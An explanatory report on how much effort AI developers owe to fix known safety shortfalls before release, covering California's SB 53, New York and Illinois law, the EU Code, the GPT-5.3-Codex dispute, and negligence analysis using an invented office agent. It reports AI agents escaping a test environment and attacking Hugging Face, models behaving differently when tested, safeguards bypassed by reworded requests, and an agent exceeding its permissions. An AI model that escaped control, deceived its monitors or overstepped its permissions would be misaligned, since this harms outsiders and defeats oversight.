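# Duties of AI developers to reduce known safety shortfalls before release

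## What a known shortfall is, and what kinds of duty might follow

AI developers are the companies that train AI models and offer them to the public, businesses and governments. Before releasing a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and add safeguards where the tests suggest they are needed. By the launch date, a developer may still have an unresolved test failure, a safeguard that attackers can get around, or a risk that nobody has examined. The developer must then decide whether to release the model anyway, and the people who would be harmed if things went wrong usually have no part in the decision.

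The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two pressures to release a system despite a known shortfall. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, so a company does not bear all the consequences of the risks it takes. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival. Most safety practices remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. How much effort a developer owes before release is therefore still an open question, and people give quite different answers.

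### The shortfall

A known safety shortfall is a gap, found by the developer or pointed out by someone else, between how safe a system is and how safe it should be. Judging how safe it should be requires a standard, which may come from the developer's own targets, a law or a customer's specification. People also disagree about when a developer counts as knowing of a shortfall.

Release means making a system available to people outside the developer. Use inside the company is called internal deployment, and it can also hurt outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models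 without the safeguards needed to protect the public. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Shortfalls come in three kinds, and they differ mainly in how much the developer can say about the likely harm.

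A measured failure is something a system did in testing that it should not have done, and the developer knows how often it happened. Suppose an agent uses a password without permission in some share of its test tasks. The developer can roughly forecast how many times this will happen in use by multiplying that share by the number of tasks it expects customers to run.

A weak safeguard is a protection that works in ordinary use but fails when someone deliberately tries to get around it. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get harmful answers out of a model by rewording a request or breaking it into small steps. They add that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high. A developer can measure how often an attack works, but it is much harder to estimate how many people will try one or what they will do if they succeed.

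An untested risk is one that the developer knows it has not examined, or has examined only lightly, so it has no figure for the size of the risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, because flaws often escape testers, particularly those with limited access or resources. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for severe risks, treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may do.

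The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, contains a similar division. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that signatories should leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for models that grow more capable after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and mitigations that people circumvent or switch off. The match is only partial, since a model may become more capable after release in ways nobody knew about beforehand. Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers often omit these margins.

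### The release decision

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm, such as retraining, filtering, monitoring, restricted access or delay. Residual risk is the risk left after mitigation. Mitigations can require extra computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

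Many large developers publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing severe risks and deciding which safeguards a model needs. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. These plans typically use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company judged that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new security holes in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out attacks on them, without step-by-step human direction.

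The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework gives a good picture of how such a decision runs:

1. Staff put the model through automated tests. Where the results leave doubt, they can add deeper studies, such as red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
2. If the model crosses a threshold, staff work out the plausible routes to severe harm, choose safeguards for each route, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach. A Safeguards Report then covers how well the safeguards work, the residual risk and any notable limits of the evidence.
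3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or different conditions of release.
4. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, accepts or rejects the residual risk and makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the outcome.

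The advisory group only advises, and the company's leaders can decide without it. The framework concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Many known shortfalls will never come near that level. OpenAI says that its other safety work deals with lesser harms, but the procedure above does not cover them. Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so the steps may have changed since then.

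Some developers justify a decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described them as an aspiration for AI, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

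A developer that finds a shortfall has four main options, and it can combine them.

- It can fix the problem, by retraining the model or adding safeguards until the gap closes or narrows.
- It can restrict access. OpenAI did so in November 2026 with a model that finds and exploits security flaws, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported: only a small group of vetted customers received it at first.
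- It can delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that the company held back in order to meet its safety standards.
- It can release the system with a warning, for instance in the terms of use or in the system card, a document that reports a model's test results and limits.

Safety engineers rank these options. In the ranking that Ziosi and colleagues take from established safety standards, a design that is safe in itself comes first, protective devices come second and information for users comes last, because devices can fail and users may ignore what they read.

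The same standards describe a loop in which the organisation compares the risk with criteria it chose beforehand, mitigates the risk if it is too high, and reassesses until it is acceptable. For AI, the developer usually both chooses and applies the criteria. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision to accept a risk.

### Kinds of duty

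Lawyers distinguish a duty of conduct, which requires a certain effort, from a duty of result, which requires a certain outcome. A surgeon ordinarily has a duty of conduct, and so owes a patient competent treatment but does not guarantee a cure. A courier who accepts a parcel has a duty of result, and breaches it if the parcel is not delivered, however hard the courier tried. French law calls the surgeon's duty an *obligation de moyens* and the courier's an *obligation de résultat*.

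For an AI developer, running an agreed set of tests and repairing the faults they expose would be a duty of conduct. Keeping an agent's unauthorised acts below one in 20,000 tasks would be a duty of result. The choice between them determines who bears the consequences of bad luck. A developer that made every effort it owed has met a duty of conduct even if its agent later causes harm. Under a duty of result, the same developer is in breach, while a careless competitor whose agent happens to stay below the limit is not.

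Real commitments often do not fit neatly into one kind of duty. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This resembles a promise about results, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

A duty of conduct can also follow a graded standard of effort, under which the effort owed increases in defined steps with the seriousness of the risk. OpenAI's thresholds work this way. At the High level, the company must have sufficient safeguards against misuse before it deploys the model. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

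Duties differ in their source as well as their content. Four sources matter here.

A moral duty is something a developer owes other people, whether or not a court would enforce it. It can require more than the law does and apply where no law exists. Its weakness is that enforcement depends on conscience, objections from staff and public criticism.

Legislatures create statutory duties, and public authorities usually enforce them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for example, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies have started to write plans with such laws in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from the development, storage, use or deployment of its most advanced models. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May, named the California Act and the EU Code among the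 emerging legal requirements the framework addresses, and said that some of the company's internal practices go beyond those requirements.

A tort duty is a duty in civil law that people owe one another without having agreed to it. Someone who is harmed can sue for compensation, most often by arguing that the defendant was negligent. In AI cases, the claimant may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility: one that trained the model, one that built a product on it and one that put the product to use.

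A contractual duty exists because the parties agreed to it. A customer can bargain for specific tests, a maximum error rate or a right to prompt notice of faults. Usually only the parties can enforce such terms, so a stranger harmed by the system cannot.

More than one of these sources can apply to a single episode. In the Hugging Face case, the California Attorney General relies on both a statute, the state's Unfair Competition Law, and public nuisance, a long-standing legal claim against conduct that harms the community at large.

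### Five positions on how much effort is enough

Five answers compete:

1. Disclose and keep the plan: a developer must publish how it handles severe risks, report honestly on them and do what it has published.
2. Take reasonable care: a developer must take the care that a sensible firm would take in the circumstances, which is the usual test in negligence law.
3. Reduce risk as far as practicable: a developer must bring the risk down until further cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain, a test that engineers and regulators know as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".
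4. Hold until a standard is met: a developer must not release a system before it reaches a set level of safety, however long that takes.
5. Match competitors: a developer must make the effort its rivals make, because what counts is marginal risk, the risk one system adds to what rival systems already impose.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so are all its figures. It gives the five positions the same facts to work on.

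A company is about to release an agent that does office work for business customers. Pre-release tests show that the agent exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 2,000 tasks. It might, for instance, open or alter another firm's records. The company expects customers to give the agent ten million tasks a year, which at the measured rate means 5,000 unauthorised acts. Each act does an average of $2,000 of harm to outsiders, people who are neither the developer nor its customers, for a total of $10m a year.

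The company's engineers have three fixes, which they can add only in order. Fix A costs $1m and removes 60% of the unauthorised acts. Fix B costs $6m, including the cost of delaying the release, and removes 75% of the acts that remain after Fix A. Fix C costs $40m and removes 90% of what then remains. For simplicity, costs and harm both cover the first year of use.

| Fixes in place | Cost of the latest fix | Total cost | Rate of unauthorised acts | Acts a year | Harm a year |
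|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | $10m |
| A | $1m | $1m | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | $4m |
| A and B | $6m | $7m | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | $1m |
| A, B and C | $40m | $47m | 1 in 200,000 | 50 | $0.1m |

Fix A therefore prevents $6m of harm a year, Fix B a further $3m and Fix C a further $0.9m.

Whether a test reveals unauthorised acts also depends on how many tasks it includes. If each task carries the same independent chance of an unauthorised act, a test of 1,000 tasks on the unfixed agent would show none about 61% of the time. With 6,000 tasks, the chance of seeing none falls to about 5%. Once all three fixes are in place, the company would need about 600,000 tasks to bring that chance down to 5%.

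## Disclose the shortfall and keep the published plan: the duty in present statutes

Disclosure is the only one of the five positions that American state legislatures have written into law. A developer that publishes its plan, follows it and reports honestly has met its duty, even if it releases a model with a known shortfall, unless the plan promised to fix it.

### Why a legislature might stop at disclosure

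A law that required a particular safeguard, or set a success rate for safeguards, would need evidence about what works, and that evidence is limited. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature and note that the field lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care. If experts cannot yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is or how well a safeguard holds, a legislature that fixes a standard is guessing, and a wrong guess could oblige every company to spend money on the wrong protection.

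Developers hold most of the evidence that would help lawmakers judge how strict safety rules should be. Bommasani and colleagues found that outsiders know too little about companies' safety practices and pre-release testing. Once companies have to publish this information, customers and researchers can compare them, and lawmakers can use it to write stricter rules later.

A statute that requires developers to follow their published plans also turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Most large developers had safety frameworks before any law required them, but a company could drop its framework just before a launch without breaking the law. The statute still leaves engineering decisions to developers, who can revise their plans within days of learning that attackers have beaten a safeguard, while a legislature may need a year to amend a statute.

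Most defenders of disclosure defend it as the right duty for now. The California experts supply the premises of the case for disclosure, but they do not claim that it is all a developer owes. Their motto was "trust but verify", and they recommended outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful events. They declined to argue for or against any bill, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that California's statute adopts key elements of their report. Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, supporters saw the law as a first step, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

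Ignorance about which safeguard is best is a good reason to let developers choose their own methods, but a weaker reason to let them choose whether to act at all, because a developer that has found a shortfall often knows of at least one measure that would reduce it. In the invented example, the company has estimated what each fix would achieve.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

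The Act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the demanding duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500m in the previous calendar year.

It is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

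- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for these risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, how it reviews the adequacy of those mitigations before deciding to deploy, and how it handles risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The text does not expressly settle whether the company may release a model under the changed framework before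 publishing it.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card can serve as the report. A known shortfall ought to appear in the report, although the developer has to give only a summary and may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

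Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for internal deployment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

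- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception in a test that the developer designed to provoke it is not a reportable incident, so a bad test result before release will rarely have to be reported. An escape would not always be reportable either. A break-in that physically hurt nobody, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would be reportable only if it fell under the rule on deception or reached the catastrophic scale.

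No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the Act and they tell the Attorney General. This protection matters for known shortfalls because staff may be the only people who can compare the published plan with what happened.

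Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer. The maximum is $1m per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest of these developers.

### No minimum level of mitigation

These provisions do not set a level of safety that a model must reach. The company must describe its approach to mitigation in its framework and then follow it. A company with no mitigation procedures would probably fail to comply, because the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. Beyond that, the company chooses the threshold at which safeguards become necessary, how strong they must be and how much residual risk it will accept.

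In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature declared that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it knowingly left that phrase out of the enforceable duties. A developer could therefore disclose a serious weakness, explain that its plan permits release anyway, and still comply fully with the Act.

The developer would still be subject to other laws, because SB 53 adds to existing duties and does not replace them. The California Attorney General's claims over the Hugging Face attack, for instance, are based on other laws.

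SB 53 imposes a duty of conduct, and the developer mostly decides what that duty requires. If the developer promises a result in its plan, for example that attacks on a safeguard will succeed less than 1% of the time, the Act makes that result binding. The developer can avoid being bound to a result by promising only to try to achieve it.

### New York and Illinois

New York came close to a stricter rule. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but objected that its broad obligations weren't specific enough and announced that the legislature had agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements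 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), met her concerns by aligning the law with California's. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53 word for word, with a few relevant changes. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that one has occurred. A first violation can cost $1m and each later one $3m. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can make rules, including ones that require developers to report or publish more. A future regulator could use this reporting power to get better information about known shortfalls, but not to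 make developers fix them.

Illinois followed in July 2026. It was the third state to impose such duties and the first to require a yearly independent audit of compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law's definition of catastrophic risk is virtually identical to those of the other two states (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses California's wording on mitigation, so a developer again describes its own approach and then has to follow it. The risk summaries that accompany a release must be machine-readable, which should make companies' claims easier to compare. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the maximum penalties match New York's and that some duties, including the audit, start a year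 after the rest of the law.

### The European Union

The European rules go further because they require mitigation. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks from such models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, the safety requirements apply to a company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test.

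The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show compliance by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen list four risks that signatories must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

Under the Code, a signatory goes ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds those risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. Otherwise it must reduce the risks and assess them again, or hold the model back. It also reports to the AI Office why it judged the risks acceptable. A signatory that knows of an unacceptable shortfall therefore cannot comply merely by describing it.

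This rule is weak because each company sets its own criteria. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the required safety margins, which suggests that some criteria will be lenient. Unlike the three states, however, the EU gives a public body power over what happens to a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, ask the provider to mitigate a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a provider that refuses. Signatories were expected to follow the Code from August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

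The EU also asks for more information about less-than-catastrophic harm. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. Kodama and Chen add that the Code expects independent outside evaluators to test each new frontier model, unless its safety is similar to or better than an earlier model's, and that it recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release.

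| Law | What a developer must do about a known shortfall | Who judges whether it has done enough | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summarise the risk assessment at release; apply any mitigation its own framework promised | The developer; the Attorney General can sue for breach of the framework or a misleading statement | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 |
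| New York, RAISE Act | The same, under a framework that describes its methods in detail | The developer; a state office can add reporting rules, and the Attorney General can sue | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, with machine-readable summaries | The developer; an independent auditor checks compliance, and the Attorney General can sue | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
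| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Mitigate systemic risk; under the Code, proceed only after finding the risk acceptable | The developer first; the Commission can evaluate the model and ask for mitigation or withdrawal | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in effect for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). The rating meant OpenAI considered the model capable enough to help cause significant cyber harm, particularly if someone automated its use or ran it at scale.

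The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own plan. The group read the plan as requiring safeguards against misalignment once a model is rated High for cybersecurity. These safeguards protect against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with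 SB 53.

The critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

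The question of wording depends largely on whether unclear drafting counts against the company that wrote the framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against its drafter, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, and a court might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a promise it did not clearly make. But if OpenAI's explanation changed what the framework meant, it looks like a material modification, which the company would have to publish and justify.

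The evidence suggests that the shortfall was of the untested kind, or close to it. OpenAI had some results suggesting low autonomy, but no measurement that could settle the question. As OpenAI read its framework, a safeguard depended on a property that the company could not directly measure. A cautious developer would apply the safeguard anyway, but SB 53 enforces such caution only where the developer has promised it in its plan.

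The Act exempts reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading claims. It has no matching exemption from the penalty for a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, although the amount depends on the severity of the violation. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI could therefore have broken the Act while believing that it had complied.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. As of 10 February 2026, the accusation was unproven. It still shows that the parties to a case under this part of SB 53 would argue over what the plan meant and whether the company had followed it. A court could rule on those questions without deciding whether the model was safe enough to release.

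### Does the duty reward vague plans?

Suppose two developers each have an agent that exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 5,000 tasks. One has published a promise to release nothing worse than 1 in 20,000, and the other has promised to apply "appropriate" safeguards. If both release, the first has broken its plan and the second has very likely kept its plan, although the two agents are equally dangerous. A lawyer would therefore advise either company to publish the vaguer promise.

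Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, made a related complaint when he called a potential violation by OpenAI "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". In his account, a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it, and be honest about it, and it can change the plan when it needs to.

Defenders of the law can reasonably reply that a plan may not comply if it omits thresholds or the review of mitigations, because the statute lists both subjects. New York also requires detail, which makes evasion even harder. A company that replaces a precise commitment with a loose one has to publish the new text with a justification, which invites questions from journalists, customers and its own staff. Precision also benefits the company, because a business customer comparing two suppliers may trust the one that commits to a number.

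The reply works better against vagueness than against low standards. A developer can describe in detail a plan that lets it release models with serious known weaknesses. Publicity may shame it into doing better, but that depends on people who understand the plan and have some influence over the company. Customers have that influence, but the strangers whom a model might harm generally do not.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives some support to each side. OpenAI defended itself by claiming that its framework was ambiguous, which it could not have done if the framework had been clearer. But outsiders could make a specific accusation within days only because the framework and the safety report were public. One dispute cannot show whether companies are making their plans vaguer in response to the law, but comparing successive versions of the published frameworks would be a fair test.

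### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California in a LinkedIn post to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

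OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year before. In a public letter to Newsom, it had warned that large firms could absorb the cost of compliance but that "early-stage teams often cannot". Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new request could have the same effect. He said smaller developers would need more staff and technology, and the rules could become a "moat" around established companies. He also said the protections might be necessary.

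The moat objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to large developers as SB 53 now defines them, since a start-up with less than $500m in revenue would be exempt. It becomes serious if the legislature later extends the duties to smaller companies, which was part of Kimura's worry. OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but it does not show that monitoring is a bad idea.

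The request also weakens the argument for stopping at disclosure, which depends on nobody knowing which safeguards are worth requiring. OpenAI has now named one after an incident in its own laboratory, even though it said its new safeguards were costly and delayed its research. A duty to monitor would set a minimum that no company could omit from its plan. The duty would still be limited, because it concerns incidents during development and would not require a developer to fix a weakness that its tests had found before release.

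### The invented example

The company in the invented example knows that its agent exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 2,000 tasks. On the disclosure view, it must publish that figure, explain how it tested the agent, and say which of the three fixes it has installed. It may not tell customers that testing found no significant problems.

Whether the company must fix the agent depends on its plan. Suppose the plan promises that no agent will go on sale with a rate above 1 in 10,000. Fix A alone only brings the rate down to 1 in 5,000, so the company must add Fix B as well, at a total cost of $7m. If the plan contains no such promise, the company can release the agent with no fixes and expect it to do $10m of harm a year, even though Fix A would prevent $6m of that harm and costs $1m. This is the most troubling result of the position, and disclosure does little to help, because the victims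 are outsiders who never chose to use the agent.

The state laws as they stand would require even less. They cover single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1bn of property, and each act here does $2,000 of harm, so none of the three would require the company to mention the problem. Even if the harm had been catastrophic and the plan explicit, the penalty might still be much smaller than the cost of compliance. If a California court treated the release as one violation, the company would pay at most $1m for skipping $7m of fixes.

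The EU rules could require more if the agent runs on a model above the European threshold. An agent that ignores the limits on its permissions may be showing an early sign of loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must assess. If that risk were unacceptable under the company's own criteria, the company would have to reduce it or withhold the agent. But the company might decide that many small losses do not amount to a systemic risk, and with losses of $10m a year across its whole customer base, it would have a reasonable argument.

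## Take reasonable care: the duty in negligence and product liability law

A company can publish its test results, fix nothing and still comply with the disclosure statutes. If its AI agent then harms an outsider, that person can sue, and a court will have to decide whether the company took reasonable care. American courts apply this test to driving, building and most other risky activities, and can apply it to AI without a new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI developers therefore already face considerable liability, although there was little case law on general-purpose models when it was written. Each state has its own tort law, so the same release could be negligent in one state and lawful in another.

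### What a claimant must prove

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things, and must show that each is more likely than not:

- Duty: the defendant had to take care not to harm the claimant. A company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, including strangers.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is not too remote.
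- Damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate, usually bodily injury or damage to property.

The standard of care is objective, as Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. A developer cannot excuse itself by claiming ignorance of a common technique, but it does not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use. A known shortfall makes breach easier to prove, because the developer can hardly claim that a harm its own tests predicted was unforeseeable.

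Defendants seldom dispute that they owed a duty of care, except when a third party's crime caused the harm. People generally have no duty to stop a third party from committing a crime, unless they have a special relationship with someone involved or have made the danger worse. OpenAI has relied on this rule in lawsuits over two mass shootings.

Negligence law is also limited by the need for damage. The duty of reasonable care governs conduct, but courts award compensation only after that conduct causes harm. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence. A developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model is in the same position if the model causes no harm.

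### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man whose job was to look after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happened (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

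B < P × L.

A developer with several possible fixes should apply the formula to each added fix in turn. P × L then stands for the expected harm that the next fix would prevent. The steps are:

1. Estimate the yearly harm with the current fixes in place.
2. Estimate the yearly harm with the next fix added.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first to get the benefit of that fix.
4. Compare the benefit with the cost of that fix alone. If the fix costs less, the developer owes it and moves on to the next one.

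Juries do not have to do this arithmetic, and many judges never mention the formula. It is appealing because it identifies the precautions that save more than they cost. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar aim for product liability, which in theory leads producers to take precautions when the damage averted justifies the cost.

In the invented example, reasonable care requires the company to make Fix A, which costs $1m and prevents $6m of harm a year. It does not require Fix B, which costs $6m and prevents a further $3m, or Fix C, which costs $40m and prevents $0.9m. A company that adds only Fix A has therefore taken reasonable care, and outsiders must bear the remaining $4m of harm a year.

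Testing each fix separately matters because Fix B would pass only as part of a package with Fix A. Together the fixes cost $7m and prevent $9m of harm, but adding Fix B to Fix A costs $6m and prevents only $3m more.

### Adding a rare disaster

So far the example has included only small, frequent harms. Suppose the agent could also cause a $20bn disaster, perhaps by corrupting the records of a large payment network. Fix B would halve the chance of this, and the other fixes would not affect it. Whether reasonable care requires Fix B then depends on how likely the disaster is.

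| Chance of the disaster in a year, without Fix B | Value of halving that chance | Total yearly benefit of Fix B | Does the company owe Fix B, at $6m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $3m | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.1m | $3.1m | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1m | $4m | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10m | $13m | Yes |

The verdict can depend on a probability that nobody can measure well. It changes when the yearly chance of disaster is about 1 in 3,300, and no company could establish from experience whether its agent was above or below that threshold. To rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 3,300 with 95% confidence, it would have to observe about 10,000 years of similar use without a disaster. Engineers can reason from near misses and simulated attacks instead, but two careful teams could still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

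Uncertainty about the risk does not always excuse the company. If it thinks 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely to be right, the average benefit of Fix B is $8.05m, and it has a duty to make the fix until it learns more. A study that could settle the question would have a 50% chance of showing that the company could skip Fix B, for a net saving of $2.9m, so the study is worth up to $1.45m. On this reasoning, a developer can be negligent for leaving a risk untested when a test would have been cheap. The weak point is the assumption that the two figures are equally likely, which is a guess.

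People will also guess differently at different times. Before release, a company that wants to launch has a reason to choose a low figure. After a disaster, jurors may find it hard to believe that it was ever a 1-in-100,000 event.

### Industry custom

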